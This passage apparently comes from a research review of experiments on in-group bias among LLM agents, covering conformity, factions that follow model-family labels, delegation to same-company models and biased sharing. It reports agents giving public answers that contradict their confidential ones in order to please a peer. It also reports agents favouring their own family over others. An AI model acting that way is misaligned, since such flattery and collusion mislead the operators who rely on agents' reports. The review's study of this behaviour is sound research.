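The next table shows what this did to accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the personas differed most.

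| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gained little or nothing when the dissimilar peer answered correctly, but Qwen3-8B gained a lot. When the two peers' personas were about equally close to GPT-4o's own, it did about as well whichever peer was right (72% and 73%).

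A persona can also suggest expertise, which makes these results harder to interpret. In one of the paper's sample prompts, a software engineer hears from a data scientist and an artist. The agent may trust the data scientist because their personas are similar, or because it expects a data scientist to reason better. Hiding the peers' personas brought the preference close to zero, but it also hid their expertise, so the result fits both explanations. A better test would show the same two peers to an agent with an artist's persona. If the preference comes from expertise, that agent should also prefer the data scientist. Lei and colleagues started from a wide variety of personas, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

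The agents were also playing characters, and a model may side with similar people because that fits the character. The models in the family-label experiment had only their real family to go by. Still, in both experiments the bias was worse when the questions were harder. Across the 57 subjects of the exam benchmark MMLU, GPT-4o favoured similar peers more in the subjects where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70). Two elaborate procedures that made the agent argue several sides reduced the preference less than a plain instruction to judge answers on their merits and disregard similarity.

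### Endorsements by others

An agent may also follow a peer because other agents have followed it before. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking whether a group should display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. The prompt gave the model a preference for one fruit, and another agent then supported the other fruit. In one condition, the model also read a record of two earlier meetings in which that agent had proposed a meeting time and a wall colour. Several others had backed the agent both times, and its proposals had won by a wide margin.

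Four of the six models, all but GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B, voted with the endorsed speaker more often than with one who didn't appear in the record. The endorsements may not be the only cause, because the endorsed speaker was also the only one whose name the models had seen before. Adding a third speaker who had attended the meetings but won no support would separate the effect of endorsement from the effect of a familiar name.

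A variant with shirt colours avoids this problem. The record mentioned that the popular speaker wore a green shirt, and a newcomer in either a green or a yellow shirt then gave an opinion. Three of the six models followed the newcomer more often when it wore green, one followed it more often when it wore yellow, and two never followed it. This is weak evidence that influence can spread through an irrelevant label, but it suggests one way a model family's name could gain influence. If agents from one family win a few early votes, other agents may start to defer to the name.

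Four of the same six models also gave up their assigned preference more often when others could see their votes than in a secret ballot. GPT-5.1 did so only when the prompt added that the vote would count in a performance review or that the group would keep working together.

Endorsements made in public may therefore be poor evidence of what an agent would say in private. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference. Two agents spent five rounds discussing a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to submit a manuscript early. At each turn, an agent gave one answer that the other would see and one that it was told would stay confidential. Some prompts also gave one agent a reason to please the other, such as a past favour or a future grant that depended on the outcome, but never told it to agree.

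The agent's public and confidential positions differed about 3% of the time without such a reason and about 40% of the time with one, although the models varied greatly.

| Model | No added reason | Past reason to please the other agent | Future reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 92% | 91% |
| Grok 4 | 0% | 85% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 60% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0% | 37% | 8% |
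| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 9% | 9% |

The word "confidential" can't be the cause by itself, because the agents saw it in every condition. Extra background that strengthened each agent's own position had almost no effect, so the reason to please the other agent must have mattered. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential answer as the model's true belief, and a model that plays a junior researcher well might be expected to hold back in front of a senior one. Whether or not the confidential answer is a true belief, it would be a mistake to count the public answers as endorsements. Both agents in a conversation ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether agents are more willing to flatter related models than unrelated ones.

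### Hiding who wrote each answer

If names and labels cause the trouble, removing them is a simple remedy. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested this remedy in debates between five copies of the same model. Each copy answered a question, read one other copy's answer and answered again. Debate prompts normally tell an agent which of the two earlier answers was its own. The anonymous version showed both answers without saying who wrote them.

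For cases where the two answers differed, the researchers compared how often an agent adopted the peer's answer with how often it kept its own. Some of the difference between these rates could reflect what the agent believed about the question. To separate the effect of belief from that of identity, they modelled an agent as giving some weight to each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to that answer's weight, and the agent then picks each answer with a probability proportional to its total weight.

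Suppose an agent starts with a weight of 6 on its own answer and 4 on the peer's. If it adds 1 for its own answer and 3 for the peer's, both totals are 7, and it is equally likely to choose either. If it doesn't know who wrote which, it has to treat them alike and adds 2 to each. The totals are then 8 and 6, so it keeps its own answer 57% of the time and switches 43% of the time. In general, the bias due to identity is

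(peer's rate − own rate, names shown) − (peer's rate − own rate, names hidden)

which here is 0 − (−14), or 14 percentage points in the peer's favour.

The anonymous version also has a natural benchmark. All five agents are copies, so it is arbitrary which of two conflicting answers is the agent's own and which is its peer's. Over many questions, an agent that doesn't know whose answer is whose should pick each about equally often. The table gives the results on a set of medical exam questions.

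| Model | Took peer's answer / kept own, authors shown | Took peer's answer / kept own, authors hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% / 27% | 50% / 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% / 49% | 41% / 48% |

Across five models and four sets of questions, identity labels made the model favour its peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions were Mistral 7B. Most models therefore trusted a copy of themselves more than their own earlier answer, although a copy is no more accurate. Llama and Mistral didn't choose evenly between the two answers when the authors were hidden, so something besides the labels, perhaps the order of the answers, may also have affected them.

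Hiding who wrote each answer reduced harmful switches more than helpful ones. On the medical questions, it made Qwen2.5-32B 64% less likely to switch from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one, but only 15% less likely to switch from a wrong answer to a correct one.

This was a bias towards "peer" over "self", not towards one model family over another, and all the agents in the main experiment were copies of one another. Dietrich's earlier test with AI judges hid the models' names but not which score was the judge's own, which may explain why it found no clear effect. Hiding who wrote each answer should still work against bias from family labels, but not against favouritism based on writing style. When peers differ in quality, it also prevents an agent from using what it has learned about which ones are reliable.

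## Experiments on whom agents contact, follow and elect

Del Giudice and colleagues let agents choose whom to message and whom to vote for, whereas agents in the conformity experiments could not choose whose answers they saw. The researchers put models from several families into one group and varied only what they told the agents about one another's model family.

### Leader election and exclusion

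The agents ran on five open-weight models, one each from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM families. Groups of nine used three families, groups of twelve used four and groups of 25 used all five. Some groups had equal numbers of agents from each family, while others were uneven, such as a group of twelve split 4, 3, 3 and 2.

In the leader-election game, the group had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least three quarters of the votes. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two peers of its choice. Agents could vote for themselves and were told in the prompt that the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans.

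In the exclusion game, agents voted to remove one another. An agent left when about two-thirds of the remaining agents voted against it, and the group won when it shrank to the size of its smallest family. A balanced group of twelve therefore had to remove nine agents in 20 rounds to get down to three, and the first removal required eight votes.

The whole group won or lost together in both games. Agents had no personas or private goals, and supporting a relative earned them nothing.

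The researchers ran each configuration 50 times. Without labels, agents saw only numbered names, such as "agent_3", for themselves and their peers. With true labels, they also saw their own family and everyone else's. With false labels, the researchers shuffled the family names so that no agent kept its own. They then repeated the labelled runs with colours, such as teal and coral, instead of family names. In some of these runs each colour matched a real family, and in others the researchers mixed the colours across families.

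### How to detect a faction

To see whether a group had split, the researchers turned each run into an agreement graph, a network in which the arrow from A to B records how often B's vote agreed with A's message. The weight of the arrow is

rounds in which A messaged B and B's next vote matched A's / rounds in which A messaged B

If A messages B in four rounds, and B's next vote matches the one A sent in three of them, the weight is 0.75.

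The researchers then divided the average weight for pairs that shared a label by the average for pairs that didn't. For example, averages of 0.6 and 0.3 give a ratio of 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that labels made no difference.

This ratio mixes whom agents contact with whom they follow, because a pair that never exchanged a message counts as zero. Suppose agents message 80% of their same-label peers and 40% of the others during a game, and recipients agree with 75% of messages whoever sent them. The average is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 for same-label pairs and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 for the others. The ratio is again 2, although recipients follow both groups equally. A high weight also doesn't prove influence, since B may have been voting the same way before A's message arrived.

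The other statistic starts from the groups that actually formed. An algorithm that can't see the labels sorts the agents into communities whose members often agreed. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) then measures how well those communities match the labels:

AMI = (I − C) / (M − C)

Here, I is how much information an agent's community gives about the agent's label, C is the average value of I for random groupings of the same sizes, and M is its value for a perfect match. A score of 0 means the communities match the labels no better than chance, and 1 means they are identical. Del Giudice and colleagues counted a group as factional only when both the ratio and the AMI were significantly above chance.

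### Factions that followed false labels

By this standard, factions formed in all 24 experiments with true or false family names and in none of the 12 without labels. The table shows the balanced groups of twelve.

| What agents saw, and the grouping tested | Election: ratio | Election: AMI | Exclusion: ratio | Exclusion: AMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, tested against true families | 1.16 | 0.06 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
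| True family names | 1.74 | 0.31 | 2.98 | 0.62 |
| False family names, tested against the names | 1.45 | 0.23 | 2.49 | 0.58 |
| False family names, tested against true families | 1.10 | 0.04 | 1.09 | 0.03 |
| Colours that cut across families, tested against the colours | 1.51 | 0.21 | 3.38 | 0.75 |

The runs with false names separate the effect of agents being related from the effect of their being told that they are. In those elections, the communities matched the false names with a score of 0.23 and the true families with a score of only 0.04. The runs with colours show that the reputation of particular companies isn't the only cause, because a colour such as teal has no such reputation.

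The true families passed the test for a faction in only two of the twelve experiments with false names, both in groups of nine split 4, 3 and 2. When every agent in such a group takes another family's name, all the members of at least one family get the same false name, so agents that follow the false names will also seem to follow the true families.

Agents usually accepted false labels about their own model family. When the researchers asked which family they belonged to, models with a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%. Models without a label named the right family in 35% of answers. In one election, a Qwen model labelled as GPT argued that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence" and moved its vote to another agent labelled GPT. In the groups of twelve with true labels, about 60% of election messages named a model family,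 while none did in the unlabelled groups.

Sharing a model may still have strengthened the effect of sharing a label. In balanced elections with nine agents, the AMI was 0.53 with true family names and 0.35 with false ones. With colours, it was 0.43 when each colour matched a real family and 0.28 when the colours cut across families. Copies of one model may react to a label in the same way and so vote together. But the exclusion game with colours gave the opposite result, 0.82 when the colours matched the families and 0.95 when they didn't, so the evidence is mixed.

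Factions also formed when the researchers replaced Gemma with another model, Seed-OSS. The balanced groups of twelve with true labels still split, though less sharply. The AMI fell from 0.31 to 0.22 in elections and from 0.62 to 0.40 in exclusion.

### Writing style

Judges tend to favour familiar text, so agents might have found their relatives' messages more persuasive even without a label. Del Giudice and colleagues measured how probable each agent's messages were under its peers' models. Messages from a relative were more predictable, by up to 0.07 units of log-probability per character.

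They call this gap small, but over a 200-character message it adds up to 14 units, which would make the message about a million times more probable under a relative's model than under an unrelated one. A better reason to think style mattered little in these games is that the unlabelled groups had the same gap and didn't split.

The researchers also measured how much probability each agent gave to a peer's vote just before casting its own. Without labels, agents on average gave only slightly more to votes from their own model family. The difference grew when labels were visible, and when the labels were false, it depended on the labeled family rather than the actual one. In balanced exclusion games with true labels, however, GPT-OSS gave slightly less probability to votes from its own family than to those from others.

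### Favouritism or coordination

The factions may form because labels give agents an easy way to coordinate, not because agents prefer their own kind. Agents identified only by number have almost nothing to organise around. In one exclusion game, an agent labelled Gemma proposed removing a GPT agent because that would cut the GPT group from three to two and leave the other families at three. Any shared tag could serve this purpose, which would explain why colours worked at least as well as family names in most exclusion games.

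Such a plan can make a faction appear in the statistics without any favouritism. If most of the group agrees to remove the coral agents, those agents will probably vote for someone else. The agreement graph then shows a coral community, although the others might just as easily have picked teal.

The prompts may also have encouraged agents to think in blocs. A leader who speaks to humans for the whole group sounds like a representative with a constituency. In the exclusion game, the number of survivors needed to win equaled the size of the smallest family, so one family could supply all of them. Agents weren't told to think this way, and groups without labels received the same rules, but a task such as reviewing code would give agents less reason to act on a label.

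If labels were only a tool for coordination, though, they were a bad one, because labelled groups took longer to agree.

### What the labels cost

The next table compares groups without labels to groups with true labels, averaged over balanced and uneven groups. Tokens are the word fragments a model generates, so token counts measure how much the agents wrote, including their private reasoning. Failed runs count at their full length.

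| Task | Agents | Success, no labels → true labels | Rounds | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election | 9 | 100% → 96% | 6.9 → 9.8 | 91 → 161 |
| Leader election | 12 | 99% → 86% | 7.2 → 10.5 | 114 → 208 |
| Leader election | 25 | 99% → 84% | 7.9 → 10.9 | 216 → 403 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% → 89% | 12.0 → 13.9 | 166 → 227 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% → 50% | 17.3 → 18.8 | 219 → 295 |
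| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623 → 711 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 9 | 82% → 75% | 8.4 → 11.0 | 316 → 346 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 12 | 72% → 64% | 12.6 → 14.5 | 395 → 430 |

Across the two games, labels added about 30% to the rounds and 55% to the tokens. The average success rate fell from 96% to 81%. These averages leave out the exclusion game with 25 agents, which almost no group won, even without labels and with a limit of 30 rounds. In elections with twelve agents, labeled agents needed more rounds and wrote about 25% more in each one. False labels also hurt performance, though usually a little less than true ones. With false names, 96% of the elections with twelve agents and 58% of the exclusion games succeeded.

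These costs would probably be smaller under a plurality rule, which doesn't require blocs to support one another.

Del Giudice and colleagues repeated the election with the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, because a task with right answers gives agents a better basis for voting than labels. Each agent stated its own answer every round, and the elected leader's answer became the group's. Factions formed again. In balanced groups of twelve, the AMI was 0.02 without labels and 0.35 with true labels. With false labels, it was 0.31 for the label and 0.13 for the true family.

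Labelled groups gave a correct answer less often, but electing nobody counted as a failure, just as electing an agent with a wrong answer did. The lower success rate therefore doesn't show that labels made the agents reason worse.

In one run, a label did seem to mislead an agent. A Qwen agent had the right answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had answered C, on the grounds that Qwen models are "usually reliable". Two Qwen peers it had chosen to contact then told it C, and it switched. The agent it had voted for won the election with seven of nine ballots, and the group got the question wrong. The messages also contained arguments about the physics, so the label may not have been the only reason for the switch.

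Mixed groups can still agree when names are visible. In Dietrich's test of a rating system, the panel with three different models resolved 61% of its disagreements after one revision with all names shown, compared with 30–45% for panels that ran on a single model. However, his judges did not choose partners or leaders.

### Partner choice among closed frontier models

Del Giudice and colleagues tested only small open-weight models of roughly 20 to 36 billion parameters. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionBench*, studied delegation among eleven models from seven companies, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model worked on tasks such as answering research questions or calling software functions, and could hand part of the work to any of the other ten, which it knew by name.

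If a model delegated at random in a pool of N models, k of them from its own company, it would pick another of that company's models (k − 1) / (N − 1) of the time. OpenAI had two of the eleven models, so by chance GPT-5.5 would have picked GPT-5.4 in 10% of its delegations. It did so in about 19 of 52, or 3.65 times as often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the other DeepSeek model 1.85 times as often as chance predicts, but that is only 5 of 27 delegations instead of about 3. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which delegated far more often, picked models from their own companies at about 1.5 times the chance rate. The Claude models picked each other about as often as chance predicts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the other Gemini model less often, at 0.70 times the chance rate.

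Gao and colleagues call this self-preference, but chance is the wrong comparison if the peers differ in quality. GPT-5.4 may have been a good choice for the work that GPT-5.5 handed over. A more informative comparison would be how often other companies' models gave GPT-5.4 similar work, much as Wang and colleagues compared their hosts with a neutral one. The names were also accurate and always visible, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the shared model. It does show that frontier models vary a great deal, and that models from the same company don't necessarily share a preference, since Google's two had opposite preferences.

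Claude and Gemini models received a disproportionate share of the work that other companies' models delegated. Such popularity can reinforce itself. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) grew networks of up to 100 agents in which each agent decided how many tokens, how many further exchanges and how much reasoning to devote to a candidate partner. An administrator program showed popular types of agent to the others more often. For example, if 50 of 100 agents are of one type and have attracted 60 of the 100 units of connection so far, and every agent gets a bonus of 0.1 units, the next candidate is of that type with probability (60 + 5) / (100 + 10), or 59%.

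Stronger models usually became central in these networks, but some assigned roles made weaker ones central instead. Increasing the influence of popularity made the group more accurate when the central agents were the stronger ones, and reducing it helped when they weren't. The program itself favoured popular types, so the experiment is better evidence of how an early preference develops than of whether models have one. A slight preference for one model family could plausibly grow in the same way.

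### Hiding family names from the agents

Del Giudice and colleagues propose hiding model families from agents and showing them only descriptions of what their peers can do. The operator would keep the names of the model families, and the program that assigns the work could still use them to route tasks, trace faults and hold the right provider accountable.

The unlabelled groups support the first part of this proposal. Their members had unique numbers, which let them address each other and remember who had said what, and they formed no factions. The descriptions have not been tested. If four agents are described as "strong at mathematics", they share a tag much like a colour, and the group might split into factions based on it.

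Some evidence suggests that agents can use such descriptions to choose better partners. Gao and colleagues wrote profile cards with each model's past success rate on seven skills. Without cards, agents picked the best peer for the skill in 14.2% of delegations. This rose to 29.5% when they could look the cards up, and to 20.8% when the same information was also in their prompt from the start. Cards built from companies' published claims and public leaderboards lowered the figure to 7.5%. Better choices didn't noticeably improve the final results, probably because agents delegated so rarely. The cards also appeared beside the models' names, so these results don't show that cards can replace names.

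Agents can also judge candidates by how they would lead. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) simulated groups that had to cooperate for the common good and found that agents most often elected leaders whose profiles favoured rewarding the group. On average, groups with elected leaders had 55% higher welfare than groups without them.

The system in *Mixture-of-Models* (2026) hides model names so that weaker models don't defer to prestigious ones and models can't bribe each other. It shows every agent the previous round's votes and prompts agents to spend more effort on the proposals that divided opinion. Showing the votes might bring back some of the deference that hiding the names removed, since agents in other experiments followed speakers their peers had endorsed.

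Hiding names keeps agents from using what they know about each family's strengths. It also keeps them from telling whether four approving reviews came from four different models or from four copies of one. The agents tested so far don't seem to use names to discount copies, since they more readily followed majorities that shared their own label. The operator is better placed to correct for copies, by counting their votes together or by sending code to a reviewer from another family without telling either agent why.

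An operator also has to remove names everywhere, both from the agents' messages and from places that are easier to miss, such as the fact-checker's report in Dietrich's system. Even then, the agents' writing may reveal their model family, since unlabelled models could still name their own family about a third of the time when asked.

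## Experiments on whom agents help and share with

An agent gives up almost nothing when it votes or sends a message. When it gives away points, money or computing time, it has less left for its own work, so sharing is a better sign of how much it values another agent's group. The simplest experiments on sharing use arbitrary groups, as Tajfel's did, and others use the names of real model families.

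### Favours that cost nothing

In *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, Lee (2026) simulated communities of twenty agents, split evenly between two groups, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, an agent met a randomly chosen peer and could compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which all began at 0.5. A compliment added 0.15 and a criticism subtracted 0.15. Agents saw their current scores before acting, so an early favour could lead to later ones.

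The agents ran on six open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. When the prompts showed the group labels, agents on all six models treated their in-group better. Qwen3 was the most biased. Its agents complimented in-group peers 14.6 percentage points more often than out-group peers, cooperated with in-group peers 15.8 points more often, and stayed neutral towards out-group peers 30.1 points more often. OLMo was the least biased, and its agents cooperated with in-group peers 6.3 points more often. By the end, trust within groups exceeded trust between groups by 0.014 for OLMo and 0.100 for Qwen3, and the gaps were still growing.

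With Falcon, the gap came from lower trust in outsiders. Its average trust score was 0.67 when the prompts hid the group labels. When the prompts showed them, trust within groups stayed at 0.67 and trust between groups fell to 0.62. Soffer and colleagues' models also discounted the other group more than they favoured their own.

The bias vanished when the labels were hidden, but this was almost guaranteed, since an agent can't favour a group if it can't see who belongs to it. The result mainly confirms that the simulation doesn't create a bias by itself. A more informative variant showed only the labels of the two agents that were meeting, instead of repeating every peer's label in the list of trust scores. Between 34% and 80% of the trust gap remained, depending on the model.

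An operator who only counted actions could miss this bias, because agents didn't gossip or criticise more when they saw the labels. For example, if an agent met both groups equally often and complimented 91% of in-group peers and 79% of out-group peers, it would compliment 85% of peers overall, the same as an agent that complimented 85% of each group. Lee found the difference only by checking who received each action. The agents' explanations were little help, since they mentioned the groups in only 7–31% of cases.

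Theories of human conflict predict that scarcity makes groups more hostile. A third condition created scarcity by letting agents cooperate or offer alliances in only two of every ten turns. The bias didn't grow significantly in any model, and in Qwen3 it fell from 0.100 to 0.062. Part of that fall may have occurred because the simulation changed any attempt beyond the limit to a neutral action. The evidence for segregated networks is weaker than the evidence for biased actions, because strong trust clustered by label only with Qwen3 and Falcon.

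In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 64 agents a version of Tajfel's allocation tables. Each agent chose one of 13 columns, which set how many points two recipients got. In one table, the first column gave 18 points to one recipient and 6 to the other, and the seventh gave 12 to each. An agent with no preference between the recipients should choose a column near the middle.

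When both recipients belonged to the same group, the average choice was close to column 7. When only one belonged to the agent's own group, the average moved to about column 4, which gave roughly 15 points to the in-group member and 9 to the outsider. The bias was stronger in a table where the outsider lost fewer points for each point the in-group member gained, and weaker in one where the outsider lost more, so the agents seem to have taken some account of the outsider's loss.

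The favouritism disappeared in all three tables when the researchers told the agents that everyone in the other group was human. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when they believe they are dealing with people. In this task, at least, agents favoured one group of agents over another but had no general preference for AI over humans.

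### When giving has a cost

None of these choices left the agent itself with less. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* compares the usual allocation task, in which agents lose nothing by giving points away, with a version in which they can keep some of the ten points. It covers fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 simulated groups.

After ten rounds of play, each agent makes several separate decisions. The prompts vary in whether they include the record of those rounds and whether they show the group labels. Favouritism is the number of points an agent gives the in-group peer minus the number it gives the outsider. The label effect is the rise in favouritism when an agent with no record sees the labels. The history effect is the further rise when it also sees the record.

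Suppose an agent without labels or a record gives each peer 3 points and keeps 4. With labels, it gives 4 to the in-group peer and 2 to the outsider, so the label effect is 2. With labels and a record, it gives 8 to the in-group peer and 1 to the outsider. Its favouritism rises from 2 to 7, so the history effect is 5.

| Model | Free giving: label effect | Free giving: history effect | Costly giving: label effect | Costly giving: history effect |
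|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 0.42 | 1.84 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 0.76 | 4.36 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 0.43 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 5.29 | 1.27 | 7.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 2.73 | 4.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.07 |

For GPT-5.6 Terra, the effects of the label and history added up to 10 points, the scale's maximum, whether giving was free or costly. When giving was free, the label alone produced nearly all of that favouritism, so history could add little. When giving was costly, the label produced 2.25 points and history the other 7.75.

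Most of the other OpenAI models followed this pattern. Twelve of them had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. Adding a cost reduced the effect in all twelve, from a median of about 6 points to about 2. When giving had a cost, history increased favouritism in 13 of the 15 models. Terra came close to its maximum favouritism after only two rounds of history, while some models were still becoming more biased after ten.

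The version in which agents could not keep points may exaggerate the effect of a label, partly because its prompt told agents that they would receive nothing either way. When the experimenter deleted that sentence from GPT-4.1 mini's prompt, the share of decisions that gave all ten points to one peer fell from over half to 25%. When the agent could keep points, the share fell to zero. If nothing is at stake, a model may act out the part of a loyal group member.

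Measuring favouritism as a difference in points also mixes it with generosity. Most models kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points without a record, but at most 2.8 with a record. Suppose one agent keeps 6 points and gives 3 to its in-group peer and 1 to the outsider, while another keeps 2 and gives 6 and 2. Both give three quarters of what they share to the in-group peer, but the difference in points is twice as large for the second. Changes in generosity could therefore explain some of the fall in the label effect and some of the history effect. They can't fully explain these effects, because a different history can make agents favour the out-group.

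The wording of the costly version also affects the results, especially for smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini. Nine stronger models showed a history effect of more than 2 points under all four wordings.

### Copying what the group did

To find out what agents learn from the record, the study replaced the real record with scripted ones. In one script, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. The last column of the table below covers a conflict between group and individual, in which each group had favoured itself, but the in-group peer in the decision had been stingy to the agent and the outsider had been generous. The decisions were costly and showed no labels, although agents could recognise peers by name.

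| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy in-group peer, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
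| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All eighteen models favoured the out-group after watching their own group do so, and showed little favouritism after watching everyone split evenly. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* concludes that the agents copy the behaviour they have seen in their group and have no fixed loyalty to it.

On this account, agents use labels to decide which strangers to apply the pattern to. History led most models to favour a newcomer with their own label over one with the other label, although neither had done anything yet. When the prompt hid the labels and gave familiar peers new names, favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. So an operator who removes the labels but keeps the names may not remove the bias if agents have already learned who belongs to which group.

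The final column of the table shows when an individual's record mattered more than group membership. The eleven stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider than to the stingy member of their own group, while the four smallest favoured the stingy member. Visible labels could reverse the preference. GPT-4.1 favoured the generous outsider by 1.6 points when labels were hidden, but the stingy in-group peer by 0.5 when they were shown.

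Some of what looks like norm-following may be repayment. When each group favoured itself, an agent's in-group peers had also been generous to the agent, so it had a reason to be generous back. The stronger models' preference for a generous outsider suggests that repayment can matter more to them than the group's example. How agents treated newcomers is better evidence of norm-following, because the newcomers had given them nothing. A version in which agents saw only their own past allocations is also better evidence. In that version, Terra still favoured its in-group by 6.33 points, even though the record didn't show what anyone had given it.

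The norm-following account also explains why GPT-6 Astra looked fair in ordinary play, where it split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. It started every game with an even split, so it saw a record of even splits and continued them. When the record was scripted so that each group favoured itself, Astra showed 5.61 points of favouritism. It showed 0.23 points when the record contained just its own past choices, and 4.96 when it contained just those of others. An Astra agent placed among agents that favour their own groups might therefore start doing the same.

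Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly, but Claude Opus 5.5 did not. Opus copied a group that favoured outsiders and repaid a generous outsider, but it hardly favoured its own group even when it had seen that pattern. Its even splits in ordinary play seem to come partly from the even record and partly from some reluctance to favour its own side.

### Betrayal, scandal and changing groups

If agents follow their group as a whole, the behaviour of the other members should matter more than an apology from one of them. To test this, the study scripted five rounds in which two in-group members targeted an agent while the rest of the group went along with it. In 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the agent afterwards gave much less to in-group members who hadn't taken part. It mostly kept the points rather than giving them to the other group.

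Apologising and returning the stolen points both helped, but in 14 models the best remedy was for the rest of the group to reprimand the offenders publicly. About fifteen rounds later, Terra's favouritism towards its in-group was 2.3 without any remedy, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the offenders returned the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. The stronger models still gave the offenders themselves almost nothing.

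Agents' statements about loyalty poorly predicted what they did. In one test, another group persecuted the agent's group, and the agent could join a neutral third group. GPT-4.1 and Astra agents never said they would leave, but all of them left when they could do so by giving up 3 of their 10 points.

Cheating by one in-group member had little effect on how agents treated the others. The cheater's points fell to zero in 14 models, but favouritism towards the rest of the group changed by less than one point. Agents also didn't become more generous to the whole group when a member won a prize and shared it, which was another failed prediction. The proposed explanation, that agents learn norms from repeated behaviour rather than single acts, is plausible but came after the result.

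Agents rarely left a group that had treated them well. Eight models never accepted a free offer to join another group, even a richer one, and six more accepted at most 10% of the time. When the richest other group invited them, GPT-4o mini always accepted and GPT-4o accepted 93% of the time, but six models, including Terra and o3, accepted at most 3% of the time. When the script moved agents to a new group, 14 of the 15 models favoured strangers from the new group over those from the old one.

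### Sharing between real model families

Unlike an arbitrary label such as Kappa, a model family's name has a reputation and can indicate to an agent that another agent is like itself. Cassel and colleagues tested whether such names affect how agents treat one another. They paired Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in seven simulated work settings. The prompts named the other agent's model but included no request to help that agent.

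In three settings, the agent controls just enough of a resource for its own work, and another agent needs some of it. The resource is time on a computing cluster, capacity for running software tests, or a purchasing budget. In the budget setting, the agent has $12,382 to buy six items. If it sends $1,987 to the other agent, it can buy only five, but the other agent can buy all eight of its items.

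The remaining four settings are about care or protection. In the first three, the agent manages a subagent that a reviewer insults, sees a peer struggling with a mathematical proof, or monitors a conversation in which one agent abuses another. In the fourth, a user asks the agent to build an experiment that might harm the model being tested, such as one that tries to provoke distress.

Across all settings, Claude helped or protected the other agent 38% of the time on average, compared with 27–32% for the other models. Claude did so 48% of the time when the other agent was a Claude model and 36% when it wasn't. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Grok agents worse than agents from other families. The largest average gap between a model's treatment of its own family and of others was 13 percentage points.

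These averages hide large differences between settings. The table covers six of these settings. In each pair of percentages, the first is for agents on the same model and the second is the average for agents on the other four models.

| Action | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up own computing jobs (share of jobs) | 23 / 18 | 28 / 22 | 13 / 17 | 4 / 41 | 14 / 18 |
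| Gave away test capacity | 75 / 26 | 100 / 94 | 90 / 85 | 50 / 98 | 100 / 98 |
| Paid for the other agent's items | 45 / 21 | 0 / 4 | 15 / 6 | 0 / 24 | 8 / 3 |
| Comforted an insulted subagent | 70 / 69 | 25 / 14 | 85 / 35 | 0 / 1 | 5 / 41 |
| Offered to help a struggling peer | 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 | 60 / 21 | 0 / 0 | 30 / 8 |
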